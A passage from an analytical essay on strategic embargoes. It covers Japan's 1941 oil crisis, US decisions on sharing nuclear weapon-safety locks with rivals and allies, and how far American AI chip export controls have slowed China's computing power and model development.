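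According to the records of these meetings, Japanese leaders made almost the same argument as Fearon. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, warned that vital supplies were dwindling daily and that Japan would become less able to act. A briefing paper for the conference predicted that if Japan made concessions to secure a temporary peace, a better-armed United States would only demand more.

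Nagano had first advised the emperor to abandon Japan's alliance with Germany and come to terms with Washington. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe also wanted an agreement and proposed meeting Roosevelt, but the Americans insisted on settling the main issues first. *JACAR*'s record of a ministers' meeting on 12 October shows that Foreign Minister Teijiro Toyoda still saw room for an agreement. Konoe resigned a few days later, and War Minister Hideki Tojo replaced him.

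Besides its need for oil, Japan was in a hurry because the military balance was shifting against it. The United States was building ships and aircraft much faster than Japan could, and had begun sending long-range bombers to the Philippines. American planners hoped the bombers would deter Japan, but did not expect to finish their preparations until March 1942, according to *The Fatal Turn*. This gave Japan a reason to attack before then. The army's chief of staff told the conference on 5 November that the balance of forces would keep getting worse, especially in the air. Tojo feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it "just sat tight".

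The conference gave diplomats only a few weeks, until early December, to reach an agreement. Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American interference in China. American officials drafted a three-month truce that would have restored some oil for civilian use, but dropped it. On 26 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull repeated the demand that Japan leave both China and Indochina. Japan's leaders approved war on 1 December, and their aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor six days later.

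### Would Japan have gone to war anyway?

The embargo was a response to Japanese conquest. Morton traces Japan's plans to expand into Southeast Asia to 1936, and by January 1941 Japanese pilots were photographing the Malayan coast and the Philippines. JACAR's *The 5th Imperial Conference* confirms that Japan's leaders settled the details of the move into southern Indochina on 2 July, more than three weeks before the asset freeze. They resolved to go ahead even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

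American oil was also fuelling the war in China, which killed millions of people. Continued sales would have helped Japan keep fighting there and perhaps attack the Soviet Union. Shea points out that by Copeland's own account, Japan would probably have started another war with or without the oil. Copeland accepts this, but says his theory explains why Japan fought the United States rather than the Soviet Union.

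Japan's internal politics also mattered. Benjamin Fordham, another critic in McAllister and colleagues, notes that assassinations had helped produce a group of leaders who would rather fight a war they expected to lose than give up great-power status. Different leaders might have accepted the American terms. Fordham also objects that Copeland studied crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, and left out great powers that stayed at peace. We therefore cannot use Copeland's cases to estimate how often a state that fears losing its trade goes to war.

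The best evidence that the embargo mattered is how the Japanese leaders' discussions changed between July and September. In July they treated war with the United States as a risk of moving south, and the conference heard no specific plan to attack American forces. In September, speaker after speaker argued that Japan had to fight soon or lose the ability to fight. Until 1941 the armed forces had hoped to get oil from the Indies peacefully, and that March the navy had only a very rough study of how to fight the United States and Britain, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, a history of Japanese war planning.

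Japanese aggression was the root cause of the Pacific War, as Record also concludes, but the embargo probably determined when the war began and may have determined whether the United States was in it from the start. The limited embargo that Roosevelt seems to have wanted would have reduced the pressure to strike in 1941. Even a delay of a few months could have mattered, because Germany's advance in Russia was slowing and, according to Morton, this was already making the Japanese government hesitate. But more Chinese people would have died during the delay.

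### What made this embargo so dangerous

Japan lost access to American scrap iron almost a year before the oil embargo and did not go to war over it. Its steelworks could keep running at a lower rate. But ships and aircraft burn oil every day, and the 1941 embargo cut off nearly all of Japan's oil imports at once.

Japan's oil stock was small enough for officials to calculate when it would run out. It would last two years at most, which left little time to wait for the war in Europe to end or for American policy to change. Each month of negotiation also used up fuel that the navy would need if the talks failed.

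Japan's leaders also saw no acceptable way to get the embargo lifted. They would have had to give up most of what they had conquered since 1937, and they feared that Washington would then demand Manchuria and Korea as well. Resuming oil sales a month at a time would not have removed this fear, since the United States could have stopped them again. Fearon notes that a state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving away part of its new strength. In 1941 that might have meant letting Japan build up a large oil reserve, which Japan could also have used against China.

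Finally, Japan could replace the embargoed oil by seizing the Dutch East Indies. Germany had occupied the Netherlands in 1940, Britain was fighting for survival, and the oilfields lay within reach of Japan's navy. Japan completed its conquest of the Indies in March 1942, about as quickly as Suzuki had predicted. If the nearest oil had been in Texas, the embargo would have weakened Japan just as much, but Japan would have had no oilfields it could seize.

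Denial of advanced technology usually lacks most of these features. A machine tool bought before an embargo keeps working afterwards, so a state that cannot buy better ones falls behind gradually. CoCom kept many computers from the Soviet Union for four decades, but Soviet forces never faced a date when they would have to stop moving. A factory is also harder to capture in working order than an oilfield, because it needs skilled staff and foreign parts. Any Chinese plan to seize Taiwan's chip plants would face this difficulty.

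The speed of the target's decline affects whether the supplier can offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the target's chance of winning in the earlier example fell by only 2 percentage points a year instead of 30, war would still be worth 9 × 48 − 100 = 332 points after a year of waiting. A concession worth 68 points this year would make waiting as good as fighting, and the supplier can offer up to 100. It could make a similar concession the next year. With a fall of 30 percentage points, even the full 100 points would be too little.

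Slow denial can still become urgent for the target if it extends to spare parts, repairs or chemicals that a factory uses up every week. The target could also face a deadline because of something it expects its rival to achieve. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state that expects a rival to build superintelligent AI first and may therefore attack before the rival succeeds.

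## Whether to withhold safety technology as well

Some technology makes a rival's weapons less likely to go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, unlike the oil that the United States withheld from Japan, which would have fuelled Japanese warships. A rival without it may have just as many weapons but less control over them. The United States has shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and refused it to others, often for reasons that had little to do with where the danger was greatest.

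### What a permissive action link does

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm or launch the weapon without the code, which commanders release only after authorising the weapon's use. The earliest PALs were little more than locks added to the firing controls. Later ones are part of the weapon's electronics, and tampering with them can disable the weapon.

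The lock protects against thieves, rogue officers and allies who might seize a weapon. It does not stop a leader who orders a launch because of a false alarm, or keep a warhead's explosives from going off in a fire. Designers prevent such accidents by other means, including explosives that are hard to set off.

American engineers developed PALs to secure nuclear weapons stationed with allies. In 1960 members of Congress touring NATO bases saw a single American sentry guarding allied aircraft that carried American nuclear bombs. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist travelling with them, pressed for a lock on the weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American weapons assigned to NATO forces.

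### Telling the Soviet Union

Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American safeguards in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. He explained the idea but gave no designs. The Soviet Union later built locks of its own.

The speech may not have made much difference. Soviet leaders distrusted their own officers and had at first put the KGB in charge of warheads, so they had reason to develop locks anyway. But the disclosure did almost no harm to the United States, so it was worthwhile even if it only slightly sped up the Soviet work.

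Sharing an idea is much easier than sharing a working device. Engineers who hear that a weapon lock is possible still have to design one for their own weapons, and they learn little about anyone else's. A finished device would save them time, but they could take it apart to learn how its makers build weapons. They would also have to trust that it contained nothing harmful.

### Quiet help for France

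American law barred direct help to France's nuclear program. President Nixon decided after taking office in 1969 that he could not stop the program and should use it as leverage, according to DefenceTalk. His administration got around the law with "negative guidance", in which American officials told the French whether their projects were heading in the right direction.

American and French technicians also discussed weapons safety. According to a declassified record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the American team was impressed that French safety practices were on a par with its own. The French kept pressing for more help with their missiles. *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program* (Walsh, 1974), a Pentagon memorandum, covered both kinds of assistance and how to expand them. Safety talks had become part of a relationship that also improved French weapons. Washington could accept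 such improvements more easily in an ally than in a rival.

The arrangement stayed secret until 1989, when the Princeton professor Richard Ullman wrote that it had "almost certainly" broken American law, although he thought it had strengthened NATO. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported that the White House confirmed sharing some nuclear weapons information since 1972 but denied breaking the law.

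### The exchanges with Chinese weapons laboratories

Agnew directed Los Alamos in the 1970s. Soon after leaving, he visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for American help with permissive action links (PALs). He took the request to Washington, where the Energy Department refused it, saying the Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. Hecker (2026), a later director of the laboratory, tells the story in his history, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

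By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling rather than safety features in the design. They thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Hecker proposed a program of cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories that would eventually include weapon safety.

The State Department approved a much narrower program in July 1994, limited at first to arms control and nonproliferation. Officials from six parts of the US government oversaw it, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), written by a project manager at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory. Both sides contributed work and equipment, and the United States sent China no money.

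The main project, in the summer of 1998, was a demonstration near Beijing of how to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the storage room, the material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans supplied sensors, alarm displays and software. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists had travelled 28 hours to attend an earlier workshop on export controls. The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. The Chinese were careful with their secrets, and one institute declined a joint study of earthquake-like signals from mines because the data might have revealed the size of past nuclear tests.

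The program collapsed in 1999, after the Cox report alleged nuclear espionage. Washington discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and Beijing broke off relations with the American laboratories for several years. A report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), objected that the exchanges had been under elaborate controls from the beginning and were just starting to produce benefits.

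Livermore was defending its own program, but the dates support its claim. The main evidence of espionage came from an informant who approached the CIA in 1995, and the joint workshops began in 1996, so they cannot have been the source of what he brought. Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1970s, but Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of espionage there. He led the laboratory for most of the period in question, so he also has a stake.

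A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and had probably used it in designing its own weapons. The panel nevertheless urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might improve safety and control over weapons. According to Hecker, the government ignored this advice.

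### Fences and goggles for Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize Pakistani nuclear weapons. The Bush administration spent almost $100 million over about six years on a secret program to help secure them, as the *New York Times* revealed in November 2007. The program provided intrusion detectors, identification systems, fencing, helicopters and night-vision goggles, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* puts the program at about 1 percent of American aid to Pakistan over the same period.

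Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) reports that the administration also considered sharing PALs but decided against it. The *Times* cited legal obstacles and some officials' worry about teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their warheads. They were also reluctant to show where they were using the other equipment, so the Americans could not be sure how much it had helped.

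### Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares several of these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 article. The United States shared safety technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with Russia in the 1990s, but withheld more advanced technology from China and Pakistan. In all these cases some American officials wanted the other country's weapons to be safer, so that wish cannot explain the different decisions.

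Ding argues that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how well the two countries' weapons scientists knew each other. McNaughton could explain an early PAL in a speech. Later safety systems were closely tied to warhead design, and much of what engineers knew about them was practical skill they had never written down, so they could share these systems only by working together. Working together also helped each side learn what the other wanted and which subjects to avoid. American and Russian laboratories began building such relationships in 1992. Similar relationships with China were just starting when the Cox report ended them, and American scientists had much weaker ties with Pakistani scientists.

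Other differences between the cases could also explain the pattern. Russia already had the world's largest nuclear arsenal, so the Americans had less to lose by sharing with it. Hecker notes that by the mid-1990s the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, compared with about 45 for China, which would have learned more from any exchange. The Soviet collapse had also made the danger of stolen weapons obvious. With so few cases, it is hard to separate these causes from the ties that Ding stresses. His theory does explain why officials who decide during a crisis to share a complex safety system may be unable to do so quickly.

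### Objections to sharing

The most common objection to sharing safety technology is that it reveals how weapons work. This is a good reason to withhold a modern PAL, but not the principle behind it or advice on guarding a storage site. Exchanges can also strengthen a rival's weapons program even if nobody gives away a secret. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories organised research, and that China later rebuilt its weapons institute along American lines. But China learned much of this from published work and from scientists who had trained at American universities, which a ban on contact between weapons laboratories would not have prevented.

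A safety program can also serve as cover for developing better weapons. During Hecker's visit in October 1994, his Chinese hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week they carried out a test without telling him. According to a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, the test proved the principles behind a new generation of warheads, which later made it possible to put several on one missile. Their explanation was partly true, because China used its last test, in July 1996, to demonstrate a safer explosive.

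Locks may also make a government more willing to keep weapons ready for use. By common accounts, Pakistan has stored many of its warheads apart from their missiles, which makes it harder to steal a usable weapon. With reliable locks, it might feel safe keeping them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ready warhead without a lock has a 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorised use each year, and that a lock cuts this to 1 in 50,000. Twenty ready warheads without locks would then carry the same total risk as 100 with them, about 0.2 percent a year. If locks led the government to go from 20 ready warheads to more than 100, the total risk of unauthorised use would rise. The larger ready force would also increase the danger of a launch on a false alarm, which a PAL does not prevent.

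This objection is a reason to share first the safety measures that do not depend on deployment, such as better guards and better records of nuclear material. The objection is weaker when the rival already keeps its missiles ready, as the Soviet Union did.

Critics also worry that sharing rewards countries for building nuclear weapons. Agnew told the *Times* that any country that joins the nuclear club should get help preventing unauthorised use. The material reward is small, since few governments would take on the cost and danger of a nuclear program to obtain fences and locks, but official acceptance may matter more to them. The aid to Pakistan also began while Khan's network was still selling centrifuges abroad, which locks on warheads could not have stopped.

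The strength of the treaty objection depends on the recipient. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, the recognised nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear state make them. Neither promise seems to bar giving China a lock, because a lock is not a weapon and the treaty counts China as a nuclear power, since it tested a bomb before 1967. The refusal Agnew received therefore looks weak as a reading of the treaty, though American secrecy laws may have been a real obstacle. Pakistan tested too late to count as a nuclear power under the treaty, so a device built into a Pakistani warhead could reasonably be seen as help in making a weapon, though a fence around a storage site could not.

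### Leaving room in the rules

Governments that deny technology to rivals can still allow safety exchange by deciding in advance which subjects scientists may discuss and who can approve others. Ideas and working practices are the easiest to allow. NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) summarises an October 2024 meeting in Paris where French officials and experts discussed "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own nuclear forces for ways they could cause an unintended launch. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that exchanges on risk management and incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation.

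The American program with China already had approved subjects and close supervision, but it still collapsed because of unrelated accusations and was very hard to restart. In 2003 the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, Linton Brooks, wrote to China offering to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the letter to state that the earlier exchanges had been legal and had benefited both countries. Brooks could get his government to agree to the first statement but not the second. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that Zhang was still calling for exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive work.

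Civilian channels made up for part of the loss. American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a separate program that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. Hecker believes that some of the improvements spread from civilian institutes to the weapons complex, but the Americans no longer had the contacts they needed to check.

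After the break, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russian weapons laboratories, as they had since the early 1990s, and they were still doing so in 2020. From what Hecker could find in Russian sources, that cooperation focused on science relevant to weapons rather than on safety and security. The end of the American exchanges therefore left China with a partner that could help it improve its weapons, while the United States lost a way to make those weapons safer and one of its few sources of information about the program.

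Official American engagement with China on nuclear security had broken down again by July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries met unofficially that month at the training centre their governments had opened ten years earlier.

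## What controls on AI chips have done so far

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips used to build the most advanced AI. As a result, China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best AI models trail American ones by months rather than years. Chinese companies have also rented many of the chips they could not legally buy.

### Why AI chips are a chokepoint

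Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations on tens of thousands of chips working together. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it.

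Chinese factories have to use older lithography machines, which can print fine patterns only by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and spoils more chips. A report by the House Select Committee on China attributes China's weaker chips and its dependence on foreign cloud computing to this inferior equipment.

Kemp found that almost any state could build a basic gas centrifuge, but only ASML has sold a working extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a 2026 study for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye think China probably won't have its own machine until after 2030.

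### The rules since 2022

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
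| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then allowed it again in July |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Began licensing sales of the much stronger H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Restricted overseas data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies |

The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on link speed.

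The Diffusion Rule would have let close allies buy AI chips almost freely while capping sales to most other countries. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the caps were meant to leave fewer spare chips worldwide that could end up in China. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge applications to export chips such as the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. The bureau still presumed refusal if a Chinese company wanted the chips for a data center abroad, so the company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

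The company could rent chips in Malaysia instead, and the newest rule deals with that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the bureau filed it. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

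Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that limit, far too few to train a leading model. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the bureau thinks buyers there are especially likely to divert them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

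The government also briefly restricted AI models themselves. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all its customers. The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

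Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government let some American companies use Mythos again two weeks later. Brittany Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June. The order had kept the models from allies and Americans as well as rivals. In November the bureau also deleted an export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

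### How far behind China is

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), another Epoch AI study, uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest data centers. Cottier and Bye worked out how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, and so how much power the chips inside could draw. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there, equal to about 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

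China could make up for smaller data centers by building more of them, so total national computing power is a better measure than data center size. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing at about nine to one. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one.

The gap in production is larger. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that its newest chip is about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. Huawei would then produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The national gap is smaller partly because Nvidia sells to the whole world, and partly because Chinese companies also use foreign chips they have bought, smuggled or rented.

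The American lead in finished models is only six to nine months, according to Wang. US senators cited estimates in the same range in a letter of 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

These estimates are weak evidence of what the controls achieved, because the quality of a model depends on more than chips. Chip controls do not prevent Chinese developers from reading published research or training their models on the outputs of American models.

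The controls explain much more of the gap in computing. David Feith, a former US official, told Congress in June 2026 that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described chip shortages. The shortages limit how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run, even when its best model is nearly as good as an American one. Parrack expects this disadvantage to grow as AI systems do more of the research, because a company with more chips can run more of these systems.

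### Smuggling, front companies and rented chips

As in the CoCom years, some buyers have used front companies and false labels. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, sometimes after replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Researchers at the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

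Huawei got around the controls on manufacturing too. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC to make more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for its Ascend AI chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B one, so those chips needed about 2.4 million dies. TSMC could have made well over half of those dies, so some of the output people cite as proof of Chinese independence probably came from Taiwan.

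Renting has probably given Chinese companies more computing than smuggling has. If a Singaporean company bought Nvidia chips for a data center in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese developer, no chip went to China or to a Chinese owner. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a Hong Kong newspaper report, says that foreign cloud services will give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal roughly 750,000 H100s if all were its newest model. If these estimates are right, China rents more computing abroad than Huawei, its leading chip designer, produces in a year.

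The largest suspected leak involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Megaspeed reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. EconoTimes reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and American agents inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case and has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing. Democrats in Congress want to know whether anyone halted the Commerce inquiry.

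The Megaspeed investigation took about a year to reach an on-site check. Even if every suspicion about Megaspeed is correct, a company can train several models in that time. The November rule makes such checks easier to justify, because a foreign data center now needs a licence to rent American chips to Chinese companies on a large scale.

But the rule governs exports, so it seems to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2026 that closing only the foreign route would push them towards American data centers. It supported a bill that would treat remote access as an export, so that the bureau could restrict both routes.

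### Huawei's progress and the unused licences

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls are making Huawei fall further behind. It estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye, writing later, expect Huawei to improve quickly but stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei plans to make larger chips, link up to 8,192 of them in one system and eventually stack layers of circuits. Nvidia is working on some of the same improvements with better factories, and expects to stack circuits about two years earlier than Huawei.

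A country can become independent of a supplier without matching its technology. For example, weak chips are better suited to answering users' questions than to training AI models, because a small group of chips can handle each request. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would provide roughly as much computing as Horinger does now.

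Washington's attempt to sell China better chips went badly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licensing records that a House committee published in November. Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the bureau approved more than 879,000. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia, and other approvals covered chips from its American rival AMD. But the records, dated 11 May, mark all the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped".

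An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the approved chips would have given China more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026. The applications suggest Chinese companies wanted even more, although sellers may have applied to sell more than they expected to.

American rules may have caused some of the delay, since the bureau required independent testing in the United States and proof that the sales would not leave American customers short. But Hart reports that Chinese buyers have avoided American chips even where licences exist, and Chinese regulators had been discouraging purchases of Nvidia's weaker chips since 2025. Nvidia has said it stopped shipping H200s to China. The records do not cover later months, so some of the chips may have arrived since.

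Refusing the chips had drawbacks for Beijing, but it guaranteed customers for Huawei. Washington may also have lost some leverage, because threatening to cut off a chip means little to a government that already refuses it. Washington still has leverage through the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and the machines that Chinese factories cannot replace.

### Did the controls cause China's effort?

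Critics of the controls often cite an earlier American ban. In 2015 the Commerce Department refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it believed China used such machines for nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest. It used Chinese-designed processors and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

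The ban cannot have started the Sunway program, whose engineers had already built a supercomputer with an earlier Chinese processor in 2011. Its effect is clearer in Tianhe-2, whose engineers replaced some of the Intel chips with a Chinese design and finished the upgrade about two years later than planned. The ban therefore delayed one machine and gave Chinese chip designers a customer. Unlike the 2022 rules, it did not restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

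The tests of causation used for India's case lead to a similar conclusion about AI chips. China had plans to develop its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. But spending rose as American pressure grew. The chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024.

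Allen has pointed out that some Chinese companies prepared for controls before Washington targeted them. By 2021 the memory-chip maker YMTC had hundreds of employees looking for ways to replace American suppliers, and the United States did not put it on its trade blacklist until December 2022. Waiting to impose controls would not have kept such a company dependent on them. But earlier American controls probably helped cause YMTC's preparations, because it had seen the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restrict sales to Huawei in 2019.

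Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that the controls often have the unintended effect of strengthening China's self-reliance and research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Beijing to protect demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, by telling public bodies what to buy and keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. It concludes that American chip sales to China would add to the country's computing power without weakening its chip industry.

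The controls probably sped up an effort China had already chosen but greatly slowed its hardest step, advanced manufacturing. The unused licences support the Institute for Progress on one point, since Beijing kept favouring Chinese chips after Washington offered better ones. But they cannot show what Beijing would have done if the United States had never imposed the controls, because after eight years of American restrictions and reversals, Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that the supply would last.

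## Whether the historical lessons carry over to AI

American chip controls have left China short of computing power, but people who fear the same AI catastrophes disagree about whether the controls make those catastrophes less likely. Supporters want time to make AI safe before a rival catches up. Critics who have studied earlier controls expect the chips to reach China anyway and China's industry to grow stronger. Others fear that the controls will push both countries into a race and make agreement on safety harder.

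### Time for safety work

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk that a lead over China would give the United States time to work on safety. If the two countries are evenly matched, he said, neither can slow down without falling behind. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States already warn that it would let China get ahead, and he thinks they are right. With a two-year lead, however, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on safety. The United States could also gain a lead by developing AI faster, but that would leave less time for care.

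Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian governments from getting the most powerful AI. In January 2026 he wrote that such AI might be only a year or two away and that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Quartz. His company competes with Chinese developers, but some people without that commercial interest agree with him. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the chip controls but objects to describing the situation in aggressively adversarial terms.

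The weak point in Amodei's plan is the size of the American lead. The best Chinese models are six to nine months behind the best American ones by recent estimates, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead.

### Leaks, unwilling allies and a stronger rival

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, argues that a coalition against China will be harder to hold together than CoCom was. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A former Biden administration official told them that the Netherlands agreed to limit sales of chipmaking equipment only "under significant duress". Washington also gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers for their factories in China, which kept its partners cooperating but weakened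 the embargo. Lind and Mastanduno expect chokepoints to work best in the short term, before the target adapts.

American policy has also been hard for partners to follow. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that differences between the Biden and Trump administrations' policies have left suppliers unable to plan.

James Lewis, a technology specialist who writes for the American think tank CEPA, bases his pessimism on a longer list of cases. The United States refused to sell Turkey drones, and Turkey built a drone industry that now competes with the American one. American limits on exporting encryption software let foreign companies take customers from American ones until Washington lifted the limits in 1999. Lewis expects chip controls to produce "a stronger Chinese AI and chip industry".

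Lewis's examples are weaker evidence about chips than they seem. No single company controlled a part that every drone needed, and encryption software needed little more than good programmers. American software companies also recovered quickly once the export limits ended. Lewis accepts that controls worked better for military jet engines, where they protected knowledge of how to build key components. Advanced chipmaking depends on similar knowledge, as well as on ASML's machines.

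A control can be useful even if it leaks. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that chip export controls impose "a large differential cost" on China even with current smuggling, and that chips able to verify their own location could nearly end the smuggling. Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, though, because a chip rented in Malaysia is still where its owner said it would be.

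### The fear of a harder race

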